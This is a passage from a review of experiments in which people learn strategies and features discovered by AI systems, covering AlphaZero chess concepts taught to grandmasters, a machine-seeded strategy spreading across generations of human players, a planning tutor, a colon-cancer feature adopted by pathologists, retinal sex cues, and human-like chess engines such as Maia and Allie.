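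A comparison group could have tested this explanation, such as players who spent the same hour on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues had a comparison group for the student networks but not for the grandmasters. Their experiment tests transfer, but it cannot show whether any improvement came from learning the concepts or from general practice.

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's choice as the answer key. This is reasonable because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but a position may have two good moves. A grandmaster who found the other one would get no credit, and would get credit later by learning to share AlphaZero's preference. A separate engine could measure how much worse each answer was than the best move, as Shin and colleagues did for professional Go. Schut and colleagues also did not measure whether the grandmasters retained the ideas or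 used them in tournaments.

### A stronger trial

Finding enough participants would be difficult. Suppose half of the observed gain came from priming, so that a comparison group would rise from 25 percent to about 35 while the taught group rose to 46. Detecting this difference with the usual 80 percent probability would take about 340 final puzzles per group, or 28 players per group solving 12 each. The real number would be higher because answers from the same player are correlated. Schut and colleagues recruited from the top 0.004 percent of internationally ranked players, and even 56 volunteers at that level would be hard to find.

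A trial could get more information from fewer people by teaching each player only half the concepts and testing them on all. Priming should raise scores on both halves, while learning a concept should help mainly with the half they studied. If a second player studied the other half, and each player's first puzzles were the other's final puzzles, differences in difficulty would largely cancel out. Markers should not know whether a player's comments came before or after study. Retesting players some months later, on positions that look unlike those in the lessons, would show whether they remembered the concepts and how widely they could apply them. Lomasov and colleagues note that the original work used only standard chess positions, so Chess960 could supply some of the unfamiliar ones.

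Better teaching might matter as much as better measurement. Schut and colleagues propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, to find out why a natural move fails. The researchers also think that players might gain deeper insight with more time, and that weaker players might need something other than prototypes.

The researchers have withheld each player's answers for privacy, but they have published all the prototypes they used in the human experiment, so another group could repeat the teaching with new players. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a replication. The nearest later work is by Press and Golubev, who asked 15 titled players to choose between pairs of machine-written explanations of chess positions and collected 232 choices. They measured the players' preferences but did not then have the players solve new positions.

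The effect on competitive play can also be measured, at least across a whole profession. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) used professional games from 1980 to 2026 to estimate how strongly the fates of different areas of the board depended on one another. Professionals have left more of these connected fights unresolved since 2016 than before, although the rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo. A similar analysis of the four grandmasters' games could check whether AlphaZero's ideas appeared more often after the study, but any change would be hard to attribute to the experiment because each player spent only an hour on the solutions and uses other engines all the time.

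## Experiments in which people learn a strategy a machine discovered

Four grandmasters are too few to split into a taught group and a comparison group. Researchers who recruit from the general public can have hundreds of people in each group, as long as the task is simple enough to learn in minutes. They can use the comparison group to measure how often people find the machine's strategy without help, which nobody knows for AlphaZero's concepts.

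The puzzle study that combined agreement, transfer and statement is the most complete of these experiments. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, the journal version of their preprint.

### A game in which early losses pay

Participants made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 one-way links. Each link was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and participants could see only the links leading out of the node they were on. They could reach the links worth 400 only by accepting at least three losses of 50. Some links near the start were worth 200, so a participant who avoided losses could still do fairly well.

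The cautious player can earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. A player who takes three losses first can earn 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650. A score above 2,000 therefore shows that a player has used the loss strategy. After three moves, the player who takes the losses can be 750 points behind the cautious one, and even with perfect play afterwards does not take the lead until the seventh move.

The machine players were small neural networks that learned by trial and error. They also saw only the links out of their current point. During training, they settled on the cautious strategy before they found the better one. They practised on 1,000 networks of points in about five minutes, enough time for a person to practise on six.

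Brinkmann and colleagues randomly assigned 1,155 people to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human, while in the other fifteen, three of the eight first-generation players were machines and all later players were human. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. The participant watched a replay of that player's moves, copied them, and then tried the same network alone. After doing this for four networks, the participant solved four new ones, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

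No participant saw the same network twice, so memorizing a sequence of moves did not help. The last generation came four generations after the machines, and its teachers were people who had learned from other people.

### How the strategy spread

Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one found the loss strategy, and four others learned it from that player. The strategy was hard to find partly because players lacked practice and partly because they avoided losses. The odds that a player would take a path with three losses were less than a third of the odds under random movement. One participant wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all".

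In the mixed populations, 90 percent of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. They scored about 405 points more per network than the first learners in the human-only populations. The lead was still 229 points in the final generation, in which every player's chain of teachers began with a machine.

The strategy lasted to the end in nine of the fifteen mixed populations. But Brinkmann and colleagues counted a generation as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so one person out of eight was enough. The fall in the average lead better shows how much the populations lost over the generations.

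About 30 to 50 percent of the people in each later generation of the mixed populations mentioned the loss strategy when they described their approach in writing. Almost nobody in the human-only populations did, apart from the group that had found it. The three people who classified these descriptions did not know which kind of population each came from. Participants never saw what earlier players had written, so the strategy spread only through demonstrations, from which many people worked out the principle.

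The loss strategy was new to the participants but not to the researchers, who had built the networks to reward it. They removed the roughly 9 percent of networks in which a rule of taking the largest immediate reward did better than a rule of seeking losses. The experiment therefore imitates machine-unique knowledge by withholding a known strategy from the participants. This is a reasonable way to study how such knowledge spreads, but it does not show how much of the knowledge in superhuman systems is as easy to pass on.

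### Three conditions for a lasting change

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery changes how people solve problems when people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see its advantage. The loss strategy meets all three conditions, because it is hard to find, it can be stated in a sentence, and the learners could see which players had the highest scores. About 87 percent of the learners chose the highest scorer they were offered.

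The researchers used pilot experiments to adjust this task until it suited their purpose. In the pilots, participants found simpler strategies without a machine, and they could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The success rate of nine populations out of fifteen is therefore weak evidence of how often machine discoveries spread in general.

According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), a press release about the study, a strategy can spread and last only if all three conditions hold. The main experiment could not show this, because it varied only whether a population included machines. Brinkmann and colleagues varied the conditions in a simulation with 20 generations of 20 players, who could use either a cautious strategy or a better one.

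Each simulated human had ten attempts to discover a strategy and on average spent only one attempt in a hundred on the better one. The five simulated machines in the first generation had at least 1,000 attempts each, and in the most favourable setting they split these evenly between the two strategies. If an attempt at the better strategy succeeds one time in a thousand, 400 humans over 20 generations would make about 40 such attempts and have a 4 percent chance of ever finding it. Five machines with 1,000 attempts each, split evenly, would make about 2,500 and have a 92 percent chance.

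A population can lose a strategy after discovering it. If each learner copied a random member of the previous generation, succeeded nine times in ten and never discovered anything alone, the share of players who knew the strategy would shrink by a tenth each generation, from a quarter at the start to about 3 percent by the twentieth. If learners could recognise better players, each would have a nine-in-ten chance of learning the strategy as long as one of the candidate teachers knew it. In the simulation, the strategy failed to last when it was hard to pass on, and the problem was worse when players could not easily tell who was doing well. Similarly, in an earlier version of the simulation, reported in the preprint, the machines' contribution disappeared when learners chose their teachers at random.

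These results follow from the model's assumptions, including that a player who has learned the better strategy always uses it. They make the three conditions more precise but are not evidence about how people behave. A 2022 experiment by some of the same researchers provides a little such evidence. People copied an algorithm's unintuitive solutions, but the effect was short-lived and later learners did not adopt the strategy, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI-Driven Cultural Evolution*.

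In expert work, the hardest condition to meet may be that learners can see the strategy's advantage. One grandmaster did not learn to give up material for space, which is the same kind of trade as the loss strategy. But in the network game, the trade paid off within ten moves, and participants saw the score.

### A tutor that corrects the planning

A machine can also correct learners while they are still deciding what to do. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested such a tutor in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, using a game in which players guide a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three moves. Each location holds a reward or a penalty of 2 or 4 at the first step, 4 or 8 at the second and 24 or 48 at the third. Before setting off, players can click on a location and pay $1 in game money to reveal its value. The clicks show which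 information players look for and in what order.

Callaway and colleagues treated planning itself as a series of decisions. A player who has revealed some of the amounts can reveal another or stop and move. Let *b* stand for what the player knows so far, *c* for the next choice and *b′* for what the player will know after it. The value of the choice is then

$$Q(b,c)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(b,c,b')+\max_{c'}Q(b',c')\right]$$

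Here *r* is the immediate payoff. For a click it is −1, and for a decision to move it is the expected winnings from the best path. The second term is the value of choosing as well as possible from then on. When nothing is left to reveal, the only choice is to move, and its value is easy to compute. The program started from those states and worked backwards until it had a value for every choice in every state of knowledge.

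The best strategy is to look at the final locations first and, on finding a reward of 48, go straight there without checking the route. This is plausible because the worst route to a 48 earns 48 − 8 − 4 = 36, and the best route to a 24 earns no more than that.

During training, the tutor compared each click with the best available choice. After a mistake, the player waited two seconds plus a time proportional to the value lost, while the tutor highlighted the locations worth inspecting. Players who moved without looking at anything waited 42 seconds. One control group practised without feedback. A second waited in the same way after a poor first move and learned which direction would have been better, but got no feedback on its clicks.

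All groups then played without feedback. In the scores below, 0 is the result of choosing a path at random and 100 is the result of the best strategy, or a close approximation to it:

| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game as in training | 94 | 74 | 77 |
| Five-step flight planning | 75 | 57 | 58 |
| Five-step flight planning, a day later | 81 | 49 | 58 |
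| Planning a road trip | 52 | 49 | 44 |

In the first three tests, the tutor's advantage over practice without feedback was between 0.44 and 0.69 standard deviations, a moderate effect. For the road trip it was only 0.18, and people trained by the tutor did not do significantly better than those given feedback on moves. The road trip had to end in a city with an airport, and hotel prices varied most in those cities, so it again helped to check the end first. Just before the test, the researchers asked everyone to describe how the lesson from training might help in planning a road trip. Even with this hint, people trained by the tutor checked an airport city first on only 46 percent of trials, though nearly all had planned backwards by the end of training. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer outside an experiment.

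This is better evidence about teaching than about discovery. People who practised the original game without feedback looked at a final location first on 66 percent of test trials, compared with 98 percent for people trained by the tutor. Many people find the tutor's strategy for themselves, whereas hardly anyone found the loss strategy in the network game.

In a further experiment, Callaway and colleagues tested the waiting time and the advice separately and together. The combination raised scores from 76 to 88, but neither had a significant effect alone. They conclude that the waiting time is especially important, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of only two points when it was used alone.

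### When a rule helps and when it harms

Some machine learning methods, such as inductive logic programming, produce explicit rules from examples and background facts. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning: Comprehensibility of Programs Learned with ILP*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could use such a rule. Participants failed to learn a relational concept from examples, but could apply the definition that the program had produced. The researchers infer that some concepts are hard for people to acquire but easy to understand once explained. These are the first two of Brinkmann and colleagues' conditions, though their experiment used imitation rather than explanation.

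Ai's two-player games showed that a correct rule can also do harm if it falls outside the cognitive window. To fall inside the window, a rule must be short enough for people to take in, and applying it must take less mental work than solving the problem without it.

Noughts and crosses shows why a strategy should be both short and easy to apply. "Play a move after which you can beat every reply" is short, but the player has to imagine each reply and find an answer to it. A list of the best move in every position takes no thought to use but is far too long to memorise. "Make two lines that each need only one more mark" is short and easy to apply, so it is more likely to help. The loss strategy is also short and easy to apply, while the long sequences in Brinkmann and colleagues' pilots were probably too much to take in.

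The two limits do not explain why a rule outside the window does harm, since the learner could ignore it. Perhaps people misapply a rule they half understand, or spend time on it that they would otherwise have spent exploring the game.

Clearer wording may not bring a strategy inside the window. Ai and colleagues used language models to explain a strategy for finding faults in circuits, but people who received the explanations did no better than people who taught themselves. The strategy involved choosing which information to gather next. Callaway and colleagues' game required the same kind of choice, and people also did not improve when they received the advice without the waiting time. People can apply a definition, such as the one in Muggleton and colleagues' experiment, as soon as they understand it, but they may also need practice with correction to use a procedure for gathering information.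 Two trials are too few to be confident of this.

### From one rule to expert knowledge

Brinkmann and colleagues used comparison groups to show that the machines caused the improvement, whereas practice or priming could explain the grandmasters' gain. Unlike the grandmaster study, the larger experiments also measured how many people already had the strategy, whether learners retained it after a day and whether they could teach it to others.

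It is much less clear whether the results apply to experts. Brinkmann and colleagues' participants spent about 14 minutes on a game they had never seen. A grandmaster has years of experience, which might make an unfamiliar idea harder to accept because of habit, or easier to learn because the grandmaster knows more ideas to connect it to. Comparing beginners with each other cannot show which effect is stronger.

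"Take the losses first" and "look at the ends first" are single rules, but Callaway and colleagues also tested their tutor on a more complicated strategy. In this version of the web game, rewards were equally large at every step, so the best strategy combined following promising paths with deciding when to stop. The tutor still raised scores from 59 to 77. But the share of planning that resembled the best strategy rose only from 0.6 percent to 16.8 percent, so most of the gain must have come from something simpler than the strategy the machine had computed.

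Expertise also includes knowing when a rule does not apply. In another of Callaway and colleagues' experiments, people kept using the tutor's strategy in a new environment where it was not especially effective. They had apparently learned the strategy without learning why it worked. In chess this would be a serious problem, because a sacrifice that wins in one position can lose in a similar-looking one. A better test would teach several machine-discovered strategies, each suited to a different kind of problem, and then mix the problems without telling people which kind each one was.

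## Image features that networks found and doctors learned to see

AlphaZero supplied the answers to the grandmasters' puzzles, and the researchers designed the games used in the experiments with the general public. Medicine offers a more independent way to check what people learn. If pathologists learn a warning sign from a network, hospital records can show whether patients with that sign died sooner, regardless of what the network would have predicted.

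### Tumour cells beside fat

The best-documented case comes from colorectal cancer. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, developed a network that predicts patients' survival from microscope slides of their tumours. They used 3,652 cases at stages II and III, where a better forecast could help doctors decide how to use chemotherapy after surgery. One network marked the tumour on each slide. A second took small image patches from the marked regions and gave each patient a risk score. Nobody told it which features of the tissue mattered. It learned from the survival records alone, by maximising

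$$\prod_{i\,:\,O_i=1}\frac{e^{f(X_i)}}{\sum_{j\,:\,T_j\ge T_i}e^{f(X_j)}}$$

Here $f(X_i)$ is the risk score for patient $i$'s slides, $T_i$ is the time of death or last follow-up, and $O_i=1$ means the patient died of the cancer. Each fraction compares a patient who died with everyone the hospital was still following at that time. If three patients remain with the same score, the fraction is 1/3. Adding 0.69 to the score of the one who died doubles that patient's $e^{f}$, and the fraction becomes 2/4. The network has to find something in the tissue that distinguishes the people who die early to raise the whole product.

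Wulczyn and colleagues then tested the network on two further groups of patients. When they compared a patient who died of the cancer within five years with one who did not, the first had the higher score about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This result is modest, and it does not show that the network is superhuman, because no pathologist made competing forecasts. But adding the score improved predictions based on nine standard facts, such as the patient's age and how far the tumour had spread. Those facts explained only 18 percent of the variation in the score, so the network had to be using something else.

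To find out what it was, the researchers sorted the patches by appearance. A different network, trained to judge whether everyday photographs look alike, turned 100,000 tumour patches into lists of numbers. A standard algorithm, *k*-means, then divided the lists into 200 clusters, assigning each patch to the cluster whose average it most resembled. The researchers calculated the percentage of each patient's tumour patches that fell into each cluster. These 200 percentages explained 73 percent of the variation in the risk score in one group of patients and 80 percent in the other. Ten of them alone explained about 60 percent.

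The survival network gave individual patches in one cluster an average score of 2.76, while the next-highest cluster averaged 0.97. Patches showing cancer inside lymph or blood vessels, a recognised danger sign, averaged 1.03. Pathologists who knew neither the scores nor the patients' outcomes examined typical patches from the top-scoring cluster and saw small groups of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The researchers named this pattern the tumour adipose feature. The percentage of a patient's tumour in this one cluster predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole network did.

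### Teaching it to pathologists

Like the grandmasters, the first learners studied prototypes. Five of the study's co-authors, two of them pathologists, looked at 50 patches from the cluster, half of them the most typical and half chosen at random. They practised on 50 more with feedback, then sorted 200 new patches, half of which came from the cluster. Their accuracy ranged from 87 to 95.5 percent, and the pathologists did slightly worse on average than the other three. The clustering algorithm supplied the correct answers, so the test showed that people could recognise the cluster, but not whether recognising it would help them with patients.

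L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested that at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience, studied and discussed the example patches, looked at the feature at several magnifications, and practised on other cases from the hospital. Each then examined the slides of 258 patients under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the outcomes, and recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

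The pathologists agreed on the exact category in 72 percent of cases. On whether the feature was widespread, they agreed in 90 percent. Since most patients did not have it in widespread form, two people guessing at the same rates would have agreed about 68 percent of the time. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the readers covered:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.68}{1-0.68}\approx 0.69$$

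L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for identifying cancer inside lymph or blood vessels on slides with the ordinary stain. Pathologists have looked for that sign for decades, so a kappa of 0.69 after a short training is impressive, although only two people took part and they had calibrated their judgements together.

After settling their disagreements, the pathologists' scores did predict survival. The hazard ratios below compare the death rate in each group with that of patients who lacked the feature, after adjustment for cancer stage:

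| Extent of the feature | Patients | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 138 | 1 |
| One place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) |
| Several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) |

Within two years, 25 of the 63 patients with the widespread form had died, compared with 32 of the other 195. The widespread form still predicted a higher death rate after the researchers adjusted for age, tumour grade and other information that doctors already had.

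L'Imperio and colleagues describe the association as "quantity-dependent", and *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a 2026 meta-analysis, takes this as a hint that risk rises steadily with the amount of tumour touching fat. The results in the table look more like a threshold. Patients with the feature in one place or in several fared no worse than those without it, although these two groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. The cause of death is also in some doubt, since the records attributed only 36 of the 123 deaths to the cancer. For those 36 deaths, the main planned comparison, which combined the two highest categories, fell just short of statistical significance.

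L'Imperio and colleagues showed that experts can learn a machine's feature well enough that their own judgements of it carry information about survival. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes this as the first demonstration, to its authors' knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. That seems fair, though nobody measured whether the pathologists' overall forecasts became more accurate or whether any patient received better treatment.

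People may not have needed a machine to find the tumour adipose feature. In 2021, the year Wulczyn and colleagues published, a group of pathologists reported a similar pattern that they had noticed without using a network. In this pattern, which they called SARIFA, tumour cells touch fat cells directly, with no connective tissue or inflammation between them. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* (2024), by the same group, describes the two features as "very similar but not identical". SARIFA requires at least five tumour cells touching fat, while patches of the tumour adipose feature can also contain some fibrous tissue. The pattern is more credible because two very different methods led to it.

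### Telling sex from a retina

Researchers studied a task that experts could not do at all, which was identifying a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Networks can do this, while ophthalmologists shown one eye of each sex can only guess which is which. The task has little medical use, but hospitals record sex for nearly every patient, so researchers can easily check the answers.

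Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network for this task and used two techniques to look for its cues. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the network's answer, marked the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Because these maps show where the cues are but not what they are, the researchers also altered photographs to make the network more confident of one answer. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

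The researchers drew 14 hypotheses from these pictures, such as that men have a larger optic disc. They measured each property in 100 new photographs, and nine differed significantly between men and women. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five differed significantly again. Men's retinas had longer vessels, with more branches and branching points. The vessels also covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The size of the disc, one of the clearest differences in the first set, did not differ significantly in the second.

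Next, Delavari and colleagues taught the surviving cues to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. The training took about 15 minutes and combined a short presentation with 50 practice pairs and feedback. Before and after it, participants looked at 100 pairs and chose the male eye in each:

| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
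| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Experience made no difference. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, in which beginners did as well as professionals once they knew what to look for. In tasks like these, finding the cue may be much harder than using it. This may not hold for chess, where a player also has to calculate.

The trained participants did about as well as the network, which ranked the two eyes of such a pair correctly 66 percent of the time on one set of photographs and 73 percent on another. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having adopted everything that the researchers had extracted from the network. But equal scores do not imply the same cues, and the published measurements give some reason for doubt. If the averages for men and women differ by *d* standard deviations, and the measurements follow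 a bell curve, choosing the eye with the more "male" value succeeds with probability

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The strongest of the five cues, the number of branching points, had a *d* of 0.30 in the larger test set and would give 58 percent. Using all five perfectly would give about 65 percent if they were independent. They are not independent, since a retina with more branches will usually have more branching points, and a figure near 60 percent is more realistic.

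The participants did better than that, perhaps because the test photographs showed larger differences or because people can see the cues better than the software measured them. The participants may also have found other cues during the 50 practice pairs. A comparison group that practised with feedback but without the presentation would have shown how much the named cues contributed.

Five cues also explain little of what larger networks can do. One network trained on about 1.8 million images would rank 97 percent of such pairs correctly, according to figures collected by Delavari and colleagues. Another approach starts from anatomy. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which the same researchers combined known clinical measurements and reached about 78 percent, which is better than the trained participants managed. They found differences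 between the sexes in colour, the shape of the optic disc and the position of an artery. These results do not show that any network uses those measurements.

### Naming the wrong feature

The images a network singles out often have several features in common. A person looking at them may name one feature while the network depends on another. As long as the two occur together, the person's feature will also predict the outcome, and the mistake can go unnoticed.

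Work on court decisions illustrates the risk that people will misdescribe what an algorithm has detected. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained an algorithm to predict which defendants judges would jail before trial in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Given only the pixels of a mug shot, it accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions. The researchers then let people interact with the algorithm and propose which facial features influenced judges. If the algorithm were responding to harsh lighting and people described the result as a tired face, their description could fit every photograph in the collection but fail once the jail changed its lighting.

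Ludwig and Mullainathan treat such descriptions as hypotheses and consider producing them valuable in itself. A person also learns something different here than in the medical cases, because the algorithm predicts judges' decisions, which may be mistaken. A judge who learned the feature might use that knowledge to stop being influenced by it.

To avoid misnaming what the network had found, Delavari and colleagues tested each of their 14 hypotheses on new photographs, and nine failed. Without those tests, ophthalmologists might have learned to compare optic disc size. But the tests only checked whether a property differs between men and women, so a property could pass even if the network doesn't use it. Networks may also differ in what they use. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes one network that relied on the fovea, the centre of sharp vision,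 and another that relied on the optic disc.

The most obvious rival explanation for the cancer feature was depth. A tumour that has grown through the bowel wall reaches fat, and doctors already know that deeper tumours are more dangerous. Wulczyn and colleagues repeated their analysis on tumours of a single depth category, and both the network's score and the amount of the feature still predicted survival. Two other clusters contained similar small groups of abnormal cells among fibrous tissue, but their patches averaged a score of only 0.74, so the cells alone cannot explain the 2.76.

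The second network grouped patches by their overall appearance, so patches with tumour beside fat may share other properties that affect the survival network's predictions more. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), an analysis of more than 4,000 patients, found that tumours touching fat were more common among patients whom deep learning rated high-risk. High scores were also associated with several established danger signs, including poorly differentiated cells and tumour budding, in which small groups of cells break away at the tumour's edge.

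Whether a wrong name for a feature matters depends on how people use the feature. The pathologists in Monza compared their scores with deaths, so the feature they scored is a useful warning sign even if the network relied on something else. But a hospital that uses the network and wants to know when it will fail needs to know what the network responds to, which correlations cannot establish. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *Explainable AI* that people can learn from such systems by combining explainability with causal reasoning. Here, researchers could replace the fat in an image patch with fibrous tissue, leave the tumour cells unchanged, and see whether the network's score falls.

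## Chess engines trained to play like humans

Seeing an engine's best move may help a chess player much less than learning to recognise tumour cells beside fat helps a pathologist, who can look for them on the next slide. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* that people often play a move an engine recommends and then find that they cannot follow it up. A superhuman engine ranks moves by how well they work with near-perfect play afterwards, so its ranking doesn't show which good moves a particular player could have found, or could learn to find next.

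### Why a weakened engine is a poor substitute

One remedy is to weaken a strong engine until it loses about as often as the learner does. Chess websites usually do this by limiting how many moves ahead the engine can look. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether weakened engines choose the same moves as people. They took Lichess games between players of similar strength and sorted them into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. They left out the first moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program picks the move that the person played.

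Limiting how far Stockfish looks ahead makes it lose more often but does not make its mistakes humanlike. Fifteen versions with different look-ahead limits matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players' moves, although it plays far better than they do.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested earlier checkpoints of Leela, the open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. An early one matched at most 26 percent of human moves, and the strongest reached 46 percent. A checkpoint between these two matched 40 percent whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it didn't resemble players of any particular level.

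Maia is a chess program that uses networks like AlphaZero's but learns from human games. It has nine networks, one for each rating band, each trained on 12 million games. Each network learns to predict the move the person played, and Maia chooses the move with the highest predicted probability, without any search. Adding even a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, because people do not calculate the way the search does.

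Each Maia network correctly predicted 51 to 53 percent of moves in its best rating band, which was usually close to the band it had trained on. The lowest accuracy was 46 percent, when the network trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100, and this equaled Leela's best result. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes, which is useful for teaching because a tutor needs to know where a pupil is likely to go wrong.

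### From Maia to Maia-3

The nine networks had learned independently, so their predictions could be inconsistent from one rating to the next. They might predict that players rated 1300 and 1500 would find a move but a player rated 1400 would miss it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Its predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27 percent of positions, compared with 1 percent for the original Maia.

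Accuracy improved less, from 51.4 percent for the best of the original networks to 53.3 percent. But accuracy counts only the top guess. Suppose that 45 percent of players at some level choose move A, 30 percent choose B and 25 percent choose C. No program can score more than 45 percent in this position, and one that knows all three percentages scores no better than one that knows only that A is the most popular. Tang and colleagues therefore also report perplexity, which measures how uncertain the predictions leave an observer about the move actually played:

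$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the program gave to the person's move in position $i$. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to guessing among four equally likely moves. Maia-2 reduced perplexity from 4.67 to 4.07.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a program that predicts the next move in a chess game from the moves so far, as a language model predicts the next word. It also predicts how long the player will think and whether they will resign. The predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. Allie resigned in 86 percent of the positions in which people did, and almost never in others.

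Zhang and colleagues used the predicted thinking time to decide how much Allie should search, so that it searches more where a person would think longer. They tested several versions of Allie, along with Maia, in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The version with variable search differed from its opponents' strength by an average of 49 Elo points, compared with 146 for Maia. The difference between the two was largest against experts. Against opponents rated 2500, this version of Allie performed at about 2530 and Maia at about 2140.

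The latest program in the Maia line is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns which squares bear on one another in a given position. They compared it with earlier programs on the test set that Zhang and colleagues had assembled, about 884,000 positions from blitz games:

| Program | Year | Move-matching accuracy |
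|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 2024 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Maia-2, which learned from slower games and takes only the current position as input. Allie and Maia-3 also use earlier moves, and a small version of Maia-3 gained 1.4 points when given the previous seven positions. *Otter* (2026) describes another program that uses the game's history and reports an accuracy of 55.2 percent for it, compared with 53.3 for Maia-2. But the Maia-2 figure comes from that program's own publication, so the two may have been tested on different positions. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves.

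For weak and average players, accuracy in predicting moves seems to level off at around 50 percent. Monroe and colleagues think this is close to the limit, because such players may choose a different move the next time they see the same position. Very strong players are more consistent but harder to model. Maia-3 made its largest gains with them, up to 5 points over earlier programs without search, and these are the gains that matter most for teaching experts.

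A coach would prefer a model of one pupil to a model of everyone with the same rating. *Matilda* summarises earlier work in which researchers continued Maia's training on a single player's games. Accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points, but this took at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the original network was often better. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports an average gain of only 0.5 percent from a similar adjustment to Maia-2. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) needs only about 20 games, because it builds a new player's profile from the profiles of players with many recorded games.

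### Finding moves within a player's reach

A human-like engine can supply what the superhuman engine's ranking leaves out. Suppose that a superhuman engine has found the best move in each of three positions, and a human-like engine estimates what share of players at each level would choose it. These numbers are invented:

| Best move in | Players rated 1100 | Players rated 1900 | Players rated 2700 |
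|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| Position B | 8% | 55% | 80% |
| Position C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A player rated 1100 has little to learn from position A, since most players at that level already find the move. Position B makes a better lesson because few weak players choose the move but more than half of the strong ones do, so it is within reach of people who improve. Hardly anyone at any level plays the move in position C, which makes it a candidate for machine-unique knowledge.

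In July 2025, the Maia project released an analysis tool, built on Maia-2, on its website (Maia Chess, 2025). The tool lets users compare Stockfish's evaluation of each move with how likely players at different levels are to choose it.

The steady rise from 8 to 55 percent is informative only if the program's predictions are coherent across ratings, so Maia-2's improvement in coherence matters more here than its extra accuracy. The small percentages in position C need a separate check. Researchers could collect thousands of strong moves that the program gave a probability of 0.1 percent and count how often people played them. There may be too few games by the very best players to do this well for them. Zhang and colleagues' test set has only 205 positions from players rated above 2850.

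A move can also be rare because people prefer another that is just as good, or because they miscalculate. Lack of time can make a move rare too. Maia-3 and Allie learned from blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had longer than that for each puzzle, so they may be able to find moves that nobody finds in blitz. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that predicts a separate thinking time for every legal move, short for a forced recapture and long for a dangerous sacrifice. These predictions might help separate moves that people find only after long thought from moves they don't find at all.

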